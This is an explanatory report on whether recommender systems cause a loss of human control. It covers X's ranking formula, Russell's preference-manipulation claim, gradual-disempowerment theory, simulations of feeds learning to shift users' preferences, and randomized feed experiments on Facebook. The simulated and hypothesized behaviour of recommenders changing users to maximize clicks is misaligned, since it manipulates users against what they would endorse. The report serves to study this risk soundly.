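# Could a gradual loss of human control to recommender systems be detected?

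## What would it mean to lose control to a recommender system?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or songs, for each user. They fill the home screens of YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and X, and billions of people get much of their news, entertainment and argument through them. Most large social platforms use engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, like, share or reply. The older alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

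Some writers on AI risk think recommender systems already steer what people believe and want in directions nobody chose. They also see feeds as an early and rather crude example of a broader, gradual loss of human influence to more capable AI. Researchers have since run large randomized experiments on feeds that bear on the first claim and, less directly, on the second. But the results can be evidence for or against a loss of control only once it is clear what losing control would mean.

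### How a feed gets made

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a well-documented example. The company released the feed's source code on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026), and X (2026) describes a version from May.

When a user opens the app, the system first gathers candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. Others come from a search across the whole platform, which represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by people the user has blocked. The system narrows a few thousand candidates to about 35 posts, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of a later version of the code.

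What happens in between is mostly prediction. A neural network takes the user's history of likes, replies and other reactions and estimates, for each candidate post, how likely the user is to take each of a list of actions. The May version lists fifteen, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

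score = Σ weight × P(action)

Welcome actions have positive weights and unwelcome ones have negative weights. JOPR gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of replying to it, the post scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10. A second post with a 4% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22, so it ranks higher even though the user is less likely to like it. If the user also has a 0.1% chance of reporting the second post, its score falls by 0.234 to −0.014.

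The code next makes some adjustments, such as marking down repeated posts by one author and posts from accounts the user does not follow. The system then sorts the list and shows the top posts.

The user's reactions feed back into the system in two ways. First, new likes and replies join the history that the network takes as input, so the feed can change the same day without any change to the network. Second, retraining changes the network itself, more slowly. The network learned to predict engagement from records of past engagement, without hand-written rules about which content is relevant, so retraining it on newer records makes its predictions reflect how people reacted to earlier feeds. X's description does not include a retraining schedule.

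The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains why the effects of a feed can't be determined from its code alone. Twitter had just become the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, and the code showed that paying subscribers got a boost in score. It didn't show how much further their posts travelled as a result, because reach depends on a feedback loop between users and the algorithm. Only Twitter could know that, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it. The code probably reveals even less about how the feed affects users' politics.

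### Russell's claim

The best-known statement of the worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in a passage quoted in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*. Russell writes that the algorithms behind social media "aren't particularly intelligent" but directly influence billions of people. Designers typically set them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what appears. Russell thinks a better way to meet this objective than supplying what each user already likes is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", because predictable users are easier to serve with items they will click on. People with extreme political views are more predictable in this way, so moving users toward extremes can increase clicks. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

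Feeds became a test case for AI risk largely because this story resembles Russell's general argument about advanced AI. As Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) summarizes it, a machine that optimizes a fixed description of our goals will end up misaligned, because nobody can list every goal and exception and weight them all correctly. A feed's objective includes clicks but not the user's political temperament, so the system can change that temperament to get more clicks. Most examples of this kind of failure come from laboratories or from thought experiments about future machines. Feeds are already in use, and a platform can switch the algorithm off for a random sample of users and see what changes, which makes Russell's argument unusually easy to check for a claim about AI risk.

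The passage also needs checking because it mixes a logical point with a historical claim. The logical point is that an optimizer that can affect its users may score better by changing them. The historical claim is that this has happened, on a scale that threatens democracies. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* accepts the first and doubts the second. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from doing it would be hidden by random noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes preferences from information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel and then watches all of it has become more predictable, but may only have found a new source of what they already wanted.

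This seems a fair challenge to the evidence as it stood, and X's published formula strengthens it. The formula scores each post by the user's predicted reaction to it and has no term for how predictable the user will be next month. Feeds may still shift preferences, but if so, they must do it less directly than Russell's wording suggests, perhaps through retraining or through the way companies choose the weights.

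### Losing influence without a takeover

Russell ends by asking the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any single such algorithm, as humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step. People hand over one task after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, and those who refuse lose ground to those who don't. This can happen without AI systems plotting or suddenly becoming more capable. Most AI risk scenarios, by contrast, involve a fairly sudden takeover, in which a system becomes much more capable, perhaps deceives its developers for a while, and then seizes a decisive advantage.

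The argument depends on why institutions serve people. One reason is that people control them explicitly, through voting, strikes and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on implicit control, which comes from institutions needing people in order to function. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to educate them and keep their consent, but that reason would be much weaker if the state lived on taxes from AI companies instead. They write that this dependence on people is easy to overlook because "we have never seen its absence".

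The paper's account of culture is the part most relevant to recommender systems. It treats beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread, much as genes do. Until now, every variant has needed people to adopt it and pass it on. Recipes, currencies and ways of settling disputes spread partly because they helped the communities that adopted them. Harmful ideas also spread, but their damage was limited because a community ruined by its ideology tended to lose out to its rivals, and the ideology declined with it.

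Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to weaken once AI systems can write, pass on and select cultural material. An idea might then spread because machines reproduce it easily, regardless of its effect on people. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies will now produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm so far is small.

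Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster. They say that recommendation algorithms and A/B tests (trials that show different users different versions of a product) have already made content more addictive, and that more capable systems would search much more efficiently for whatever holds attention. Societies do develop defences against new media, as they slowly did against spam email, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that these defences, which they call cultural "antibodies", will form too slowly.

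All of this is theory, and social media feeds match only part of it. In the classic feed, people write and read the posts, and an algorithm decides who sees what. Experiments on such feeds can therefore inform the part of the argument about selection, but they provide little evidence about a culture in which machines do the writing and much of the reading too. The supposed limit on harmful ideas is also less certain than the rest of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it was never perfect, and competition between whole communities is slow, so it may not have offered much protection against fast-moving harms.

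A gradual loss of control could be hard to detect because it could look like success. In the milder scenario, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, though the cultures remain marginal within modern states. Counting songs or surveying satisfaction would not reveal such a change, which is one reason they call for direct estimates of disempowerment. They also think people might not stop the process even if they noticed it, because the companies that gain from replacing human work can spend the proceeds on shaping the policies and public opinion that might have restrained them.

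### Influence and control

Evidence that feeds influence their users is not enough to show that those users have lost control. Teachers, friends and newspapers also change people. A good teacher may change a pupil's whole idea of what is worth wanting, and nobody would call that a loss of control.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, offer a way of drawing the line. They complain that the literature on losing control of AI rarely says what control is. Their own definition is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not ones that would come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) To be in control in this sense, a person or group has to meet four requirements:

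- It can set goals, and reset them when circumstances change.
- It has a working control loop, meaning that it can sense its surroundings, decide what to do and act.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances come up. Chin and colleagues use the older term from cybernetics, "requisite variety".
- Its lower-level goals, and those of anyone it relies on, serve its higher-level ones.

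A recommender system can interfere at several of these points. Chin and colleagues describe a voter who wants to choose well and needs a representative picture of the world to do so. A personalized feed filters that picture, which damages the voter's sensing even if their reasoning is sound. The other main example is radicalization, in which someone who wants a fair and peaceful society spends months with extreme content and ends up in an extremist group. The person's higher-level goal may not have changed, but their lower-level goals no longer serve it. On this definition, the person has lost control even if they achieve every one of their new goals.

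On this account, the teacher does not take control away from the pupil. Resetting goals is part of being in control, so a pupil who gives up one ambition for a better one has not lost any. Control is also always relative to who has it and at what level. A user can lose control of an evening to a feed and still run the rest of life competently, and individual users might all keep control of their lives while the electorate they make up loses control. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it.

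The weakness of Chin and colleagues' definition is its breadth. Under it, a person who misses a train has lost control of something. They accept this, saying that such losses happen all the time and that what matters is whether people can recover from them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar argument about permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They argue that delegating decisions to AI is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

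### A three-part test

None of these writers gives a test that can be applied directly to an experiment on a feed, so this report uses a working test that borrows from all of them but is not established in the literature. People lose control to a system when three conditions hold at once: the system influences them, the influence diverges from what they would endorse, and their ability to correct it is falling. Systems other than recommenders can also meet all three conditions, including a slot machine in a pub.

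*Influence* means that the system's choices change what people believe, want or do. For example, a pub influences its customers if it installs a gambling machine and regulars who had never gambled begin to play most evenings. But if a bookshop puts a new thriller in its window and sells fifty copies to people who had come in to buy it anyway, the display did not cause those sales.

*Divergence* means that those changes depart from what people would endorse on reflection. One of the regulars, doing his accounts, wishes he had never started. A piano pupil whose teacher has talked her into loving Bach has changed at least as much, but she is glad of it, so her case does not count as divergence. It is hard to decide whose reflection counts. At fifteen she might have refused the tastes she has at thirty, and a recruit to a cult will sincerely endorse the cult. As Chin and colleagues put it, drift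 is "felt from the inside as a shift in seemingly authentic preference". Neither the earlier self nor the later one is a fully reliable judge, and divergence is probably the hardest of the three parts to measure.

*Correctability* is people's ability, alone or together, to notice the change and undo it. The regular's correctability is falling because he now has debts he hopes to clear by winning, his friends all stand around the machine, and the landlord needs the takings too much to remove it. A reader who finds that her newspaper has turned shrill and cancels her subscription has lost none of her correctability. The definition says "alone or together" because what people can correct individually may differ from what they can correct as a group. Each user is free to leave a social network, but if everyone they know is on it, leaving is very hard, and it may take a law or a mass departure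 to change anything.

A system can influence people and become harder for them to correct without their losing control to it. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years goes where it directs and could no longer find the way without it, but still gets where they want to go. This is dependence, and it would leave the driver vulnerable if the routes ever got worse.

An experiment in which a feed changes political opinion therefore establishes influence but does not settle the other two parts. An experiment that finds no change over a few weeks is evidence against that kind of influence over that period.

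### Reading the experiments

To say that a feed influences people is to make a claim about causes, and ordinary comparisons between users are poor evidence for such claims. Suppose heavy users of an algorithmic feed hold more extreme views than light users. The feed may have made them extreme, extreme people may enjoy the feed more, or a bitter election may have increased both extremism and use of the feed. Random assignment solves this problem. If the equivalent of a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the assignment is unrelated to anyone's age, politics or temperament. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in these and all other respects, including ones nobody thought to measure. A later difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must then come from the feed. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment of this type, which Gauthier and co-workers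 ran on roughly 5,000 users of X in 2023.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political party and toward the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other 25 has a gap of 50. Affective polarization differs from disagreement over policy, since two people can want the same tax rate and still detest each other's party.

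Researchers often compare effects on different outcomes by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies across people. If the gap in party warmth has a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD changes the average gap by 2.5 points.

Some people assigned to a chronological feed in an experiment will switch back to the algorithm. The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not everyone complied. Leaving out the people who switched back would bias the comparison, because they are unlikely to be a random subset. Including them makes the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who stick with the new feed. If the new feed moves those people by 10 points, and 30% ignore it completely, the intention-to-treat effect is 7 points.

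Finally, every estimate comes with uncertainty, which researchers report as a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval matters most when the result is "no significant effect". For example, an estimate of 0.05 SD with an interval from −0.02 to 0.12 is as compatible with an effect of 0.10 SD as it is with no effect.

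## Why might a feed algorithm change what people want?

X's ranking formula doesn't reward changing the user, so Russell's claim depends on how far into the future the system is trained to optimize, which the formula doesn't specify. What a feed shows can also change what a user wants, called a preference shift, even if the system isn't trained to optimize for future results at all. Most of the evidence for either route comes from theory and simulations.

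### The next click and the next hundred

Suppose a feed shows a user one post per round, either calm or sensational. The user clicks a calm post with probability 0.5, however many they have seen. They click the first sensational post with probability 0.4, but every sensational post they see raises that probability by 0.02, up to 0.8.

Researchers call a system myopic if it maximizes only the next click. Such a system shows the calm post because its chance of a click is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the sensational post. The chances are the same in the next round, so the system never shows a sensational post.

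A system that maximizes total clicks over many rounds compares whole sequences of posts. Showing only sensational posts loses 0.10 of a click in the first round, 0.08 in the second and so on. The losses total 0.30 by round 6, when the user likes both kinds of post equally. Rounds 7 to 11 make up exactly that loss, and every later round adds a net gain.

| Rounds | Expected clicks, calm posts only | Expected clicks, sensational posts only |
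|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 75.8 |

The probability reaches 0.8 in round 21, so the 100-round total is 12.6 clicks plus 79 × 0.8 = 63.2.

The sensational feed gets more clicks than the calm one only because the user changes. If the user's tastes stayed fixed, it would get 40 clicks in 100 rounds, and a planner would show calm posts. A long-horizon system therefore has a direct incentive to change the user, because the change itself raises the total clicks that the system maximizes. A myopic system has no such incentive, because it maximizes only the next click, and any change comes after that. The planner doesn't need a theory of the user's mind, since trial and error over long enough sequences could find the better strategy.

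The usual method for this kind of training is reinforcement learning (RL), where a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the next round's reward counts relative to the present one's. A factor of 0 makes the system myopic. In the example, if the rounds go on indefinitely, the sensational feed earns more total discounted reward than the calm one when the factor is above about 0.84.

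These numbers favor the planner. If each sensational post raised the click probability by 0.001 instead of 0.02, the two feeds would tie only after 201 rounds, and over 100 rounds the calm feed would get 50 clicks and the sensational feed about 45. Small effects like this give the most force to Zach Freitas-Groff's objection, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, that matching tastes works better than changing them.

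In a 2021 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Freitas-Groff argued that news channels may well change their viewers, but probably through prolonged exposure. A feed has to recommend many videos in a row to expose someone for that long, and each recommendation immediately gets a click or doesn't. Those direct effects on clicks should be much larger than any effect on what the person does later.

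This argument is convincing for a single recommendation but less so for a long run of them. In the example, the first sensational post loses 0.1 of an expected click and raises the click probability of each later one by only 0.02, but five more sensational posts recover the loss. The harder problem for the planner is detecting this, because it would have to link a click to posts shown weeks earlier, despite everything else that happened to the user in between.

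A commenter replying in the same thread points out that extreme political content also gets clicks in the short term. Training would then probably favour a system that shows such content, even if the content had no effect on anyone's views. So a feed full of extreme posts is not in itself evidence that the system gains from changing people.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that training an algorithm only for the next click may not prevent the problem. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's input data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. For example, a feed may change its users' interests, or it may drive away some kinds of user, and those who remain may be easier to predict. The shift need not be bad. A collision alarm changes its own input data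 by preventing collisions, which is its purpose.

Krueger and colleagues draw distinctions about incentives that people often conflate. An incentive is *present* if causing the shift would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learning method keeps the system from learning to cause the shift, and *revealed* if the system would learn to do so given enough capacity and training. The system *pursues* the incentive only if it actually acts to cause the shift. In the example above, if a company judges its feed by total clicks, the incentive to show sensational posts is present, but training on the next click hides it.

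One test of when hidden incentives show up in a learner's behavior used a game in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, compared with −0.5 for never cooperating. But a myopic learner, which counts only the current round, should never cooperate, and ordinary myopic learners almost never did.

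Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate scored more, so their copies spread. In large populations the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still counted only points from the current round. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs when set to ignore the future. Its current move was usually the same as its previous one, so it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

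Krueger and colleagues also simulated a small news recommender. Showing a user an article always raises their interest in its topic, and users return more often if they see articles they like, so some shift in interests is built in. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. This extra shift appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker systems could not exploit the incentive to change interests. To remove that incentive, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

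The simulations are too small to show how large any real effect would be, but they do show that changing the training procedure can bring out a hidden incentive even when the objective stays the same. This matters for real feeds because a company may train a ranking model to optimize only immediate results, then keep whichever version brings users back.

### Estimating a shift in advance

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a new feed for such effects before releasing it. Russell is a co-author, and the paper is more careful than the passage in *Human Compatible*: it says that the degree of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The method has four steps:

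1. Collect records of what earlier feeds showed each user and what the user chose.
2. Train a model to infer the preferences behind those choices and predict how they will develop. Nobody observes preferences directly, so this step needs an assumption about how preferences turn into choices.
3. Simulate the same users under the new feed, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next.
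4. Compare the predicted preferences with a set of "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust.

The comparison needs a baseline for what users would want without the feed's influence. Carroll and colleagues use users' initial preferences as one baseline, which treats any change as suspect. Their other baseline is "natural preference shifts", the way preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random. Ideally, they would like to know how someone's preferences would develop with access to all content and the ability to take it in, but no such data exists.

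The distance from a baseline is the difference between how much the user values the items they chose under the new feed and how much they would have valued those items with their baseline preferences. If the user now values an item at 0.8 and would have valued it at 0.3 with their baseline preferences, the item adds 0.5 to the distance. Penalized training then rewards the feed for satisfying the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have under a random feed, with equal weight on each.

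The results come from simulated users, whose total value from the chosen items was as follows:

| Training | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-horizon RL produced the most engagement, but with items that users would not originally have valued at all. Myopic training moved users in the same direction, but less. With the penalty, the sum of the three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

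Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that RL would have something to exploit. Simulated users with certain preferences chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy, and RL drove users toward those preferences. Real users may not behave this way. The baselines are also debatable. A random feed also influences users, and in the simulation it moved them in the opposite direction from RL. Under the initial-preferences baseline, the piano pupil's new love of Bach would count as a harm. Distance from either baseline is a reason to look more closely at a feed, but it doesn't establish divergence under the working test, because people may endorse the change.

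In another simulation, described in the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) rewarded recommenders for shifting users' political beliefs. Sparr also describes an earlier simulation by Evans and Kasirzadeh, in which a simple reinforcement learning recommender learned to polarize users without being rewarded for it. Their simulated users became more polarized when they saw opposing views, which gave the recommender a way to polarize them. Sparr states that the thesis is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening now, or even that it is possible with current methods.

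### Drift without planning

The myopic system in the click example keeps showing calm posts only because the user never sees a sensational one. Real feeds try out new items, and users also find content elsewhere. If the user sees six sensational posts for any reason, the next one has a 0.52 chance of a click, and the myopic system switches to sensational posts permanently. The outcome for the user is then the same as under the planner, even though the myopic system doesn't plan ahead.

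Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook studied this kind of loop in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021). Their model uses matrix factorization, a common technique that predicts whether a user will like an item by comparing lists of numbers, much as X's search for candidate posts does. They assume that users who lean toward an item come to like it slightly more than the system predicts, and those who lean away slightly less. For a user with low sensitivity in their model, a predicted 60% chance of liking an item corresponds to a true chance of about 66%. The user then likes such items more often than predicted, so the system raises its estimate and shows more of them, and the user's true preference rises above the estimate again.

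Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this process has only one resting point, a user with no leanings. From any other starting point, the leanings the system infers keep growing. In simulations, some starting from real film and song ratings, the predicted chance that a user would like an item moved toward 0 or 1.

Much of this result follows from the model's assumption about taste. The model defines the user's true taste relative to the system's latest prediction, so the user always stays a little ahead of that prediction. It leaves out anything that might pull the user back, such as boredom or a friend with different tastes.

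Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, found a similar pull in another theoretical model. When a user is shown an item they like, their preferences move toward it in proportion to how much they like it. If their affinity for an item starts at 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match, and the model's step size is 0.1, it reaches 0.47 after ten showings and 0.96 after thirty. A system that knows very little about a user can therefore score well by finding one item they mildly like and repeating it. But Dean and Morgenstern also show that a feed can keep a user's preferences nearly constant, even though every item shifts them, by mixing items in the right proportions, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

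Kalimeris and colleagues also ran an experiment on Facebook users. They chose people who had seen a lot of videos with borderline nudity, which the platform allowed. Such videos had averaged more than 25% of the videos these people saw over a week. The researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the feeds of another 37,000 unchanged. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content than the others, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2% overall.

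This experiment is good evidence that the ordinary ranking had been showing these users too much borderline content, even if the only goal was engagement. It is much weaker evidence that the feed had changed what they wanted, because it measured what people saw and how they reacted. The system may have overestimated a mild interest that never changed.

### How far ahead do real feeds look?

The evidence was thinner when this debate began. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that making feeds serve users' real values should be a priority for effective altruists. They listed political radicalization and reduced cognitive capacity among the side effects of existing feeds. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was unconvinced by the four sources cited for this claim. Two were news articles, one seemed to be about users' beliefs about Facebook's algorithm,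 and the last was about phones in general. Vendrov agreed, and an October 2021 update to the post calls the evidence for concrete harms "quite weak and speculative". The post's main argument, that work on feeds would help with aligning more advanced AI, did not depend on that evidence.

Vendrov and Shah also disagreed about whether feed algorithms plan. Vendrov said a small but growing fraction of recommenders used reinforcement learning (RL) and could carry out complex new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah asked how Vendrov knew this, and thought most RL systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. This distinction may not matter much for preference shifts, because a system that only repeats past successes will still show long runs of sensational posts if those have worked before.

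Companies have since published more about how far ahead they train their systems to optimize. In *LIGE-GR*, Srinivas, He and colleagues (2026) at Meta replaced item-by-item scoring on Instagram Reels and Facebook Video with a system that plans a list of about ten videos, but no further ahead. It accounts for how earlier videos affect reactions to later ones and how likely the user is to keep watching. Time spent rose by 1.14% on Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video.

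*RecoMind* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning (RL) to optimize recommendations over a whole session. In a test on a video platform with 40 million users, the RL system led to 8.85% more videos watched and 15.81% more watches of at least ten seconds than a system that maximized only the next step. This comparison is the closest real counterpart to the two feeds in the click example, though it covers only a single session.

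Training a recommender for effects beyond the session is harder. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest (2026) wanted more users to come back over the following weeks. Data on returns are sparse and arrive late, and returns are hard to attribute to particular recommendations. The planner in the example would face much the same obstacle. So the team looked for behaviour within a session that predicts later returns, such as saving images, and trained the ranking models on that as well as on immediate engagement.

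One version doubled the training weight of engagement with topics unlike any of the user's established interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. This is fairly close to training a feed to change what people look for. However, it broadens their interests, whereas Russell worried about users becoming more extreme and predictable. Some of these users may also have just discovered something they would always have liked.

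Netflix trains on proxies for long-term satisfaction too. *GenRec* (2026) says the company gives more weight to valuable kinds of engagement in training, and prefers this to full RL because it is simpler, cheaper and more stable. The Chinese video company Kuaishou has gone further with RL. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes training on the long-run value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator, which raised weekly retention on its short-video feed by 0.021%. RL can also be used with a short horizon. Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes using it to align recommendations with users' preferences, which need not involve optimizing beyond the next list.

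Several large feeds are now trained to optimise for outcomes beyond the next click, so they at least partly meet the condition for Russell's incentive. None of these companies reports measuring what users wanted before and after, so the gains from this training could come from better matching, less repetition or changed tastes. The gains are small, which is weak evidence for Freitas-Groff's view. In the click example, changing the user raises clicks by half over 100 rounds, while longer-horizon training at Pinterest and Kuaishou raised weekly activity or retention by roughly 0.1% or less. But these systems rely on rough proxies, and the tests lasted weeks or months.

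Companies also look ahead when they decide which changes to launch. Drawing on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that large platforms run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year and care most about long-term business outcomes. A company that keeps the versions with the best long-term prospects resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests, even if every ranking model is myopic. The selection is rough because most experiments last two weeks or less and companies must extrapolate, but in a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

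Some of the exceptions involve low-quality content. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the ranking terms that demote material such as clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a comparison group after three months. In both cases a longer horizon favoured less sensational content, the reverse of the click example, presumably because users tired of sensational content instead of acquiring a taste for it. A long horizon gives a platform a reason to change its users, but which change benefits the platform most depends on how people respond to what they see.

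## What happens to people when the algorithm is switched off?

Researchers have switched off or altered the ranking for random samples of users on Facebook, Instagram and a large Indian video platform, then compared them with other users weeks later. Other teams have paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram. These experiments changed what people saw and how long they stayed, often by a lot, but most found no measurable change in political attitudes.

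### Three changes to Facebook's feed

The best-known experiments come from a partnership between Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and 17 outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Meta covered the costs but did not pay the academics and could not block a result. The academics registered their analysis plans before the data were available and had the final say over the text. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the collaboration for the project, judged the studies rigorous, but he also complained that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence (quoted in Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

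Three of the experiments changed the feed itself. All ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared the ordinary ranked feed with an altered one:

- In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed.
- In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed every post that reached a Facebook user because someone had reshared it.
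- Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, moved down all posts from friends, groups and Pages that seemed to share the user's politics, including posts about other subjects. They used a Facebook classifier to guess each user's leaning, and 23,377 people made up the final sample.

The table gives the share of the Facebook feed that came from like-minded sources and from "cross-cutting" ones, which lean the other way.

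| Feed | Like-minded sources | Cross-cutting sources | Time on Facebook, compared with ranked feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranked feed | 53.7% | 20.7% | – |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | −21% |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | −5% |
| Fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | no significant change |

The chronological feed had the largest effect on time spent, which also fell by 11% on Instagram. Some of that time went to other apps, as use of TikTok rose by 36% and YouTube by 20%. On Facebook, the mix of posts changed in ways that could pull attitudes in opposite directions. Political content rose from 13.5% of the feed to about 15.5%, and content from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.5%, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Guess and colleagues found no significant net effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge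 or turnout.

Removing reshares cut political news from 6.2% of the feed to 2.5% and reduced content from untrustworthy sources by about a third. Participants' knowledge of recent news fell by 0.07 SD (95% interval 0.04 to 0.10), presumably because they had been getting much of that news from reshares. The surveys could therefore detect a small effect, but they showed no significant change in polarization.

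The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues comes closest to testing the idea of an echo chamber, in which people hear mostly from their own side. On a typical day, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while the average person in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Seven of the eight main attitude measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed by 0.03 SD or less. The eighth, how consistently people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, rose by 0.056 SD (0.001 to 0.111), the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would predict. Nyhan and colleagues conclude that they can rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight. None of 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

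In all three experiments, the estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 SD, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.03 SD. If the gap in party warmth has a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.03 SD is three-quarters of a point on a 100-point scale. Another 2020 experiment, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political ads from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

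One reason for these results may be that political content changed less than it appears from the headline numbers. The like-minded experiment removed about 51 like-minded posts a day. If 13.5% of them were political, as in the control group's feed overall, that was about seven political posts a day, for people who also had television, friends and the rest of the internet. Nyhan and colleagues add that opinions are especially hard to shift during a contentious presidential election. For ethical reasons, they also tested only a decrease in exposure to like-minded content, and an increase might have a larger effect.

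Users also partly compensated for the change. When people in the treatment group saw a like-minded post, they were more likely than the control group to comment on it or reshare it (by 0.13 SD). They saw more cross-cutting posts but reacted to a smaller share of them. This suggests their tastes hardly changed in three months, though it doesn't show where those tastes came from.

### Paying people to leave

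Deactivation experiments remove the ranking along with everything else on the platform, including friends' posts, groups and ads, so they can't isolate the algorithm's effect. But if ranking strongly polarizes users from week to week, leaving the platform should have a visible effect on polarization.

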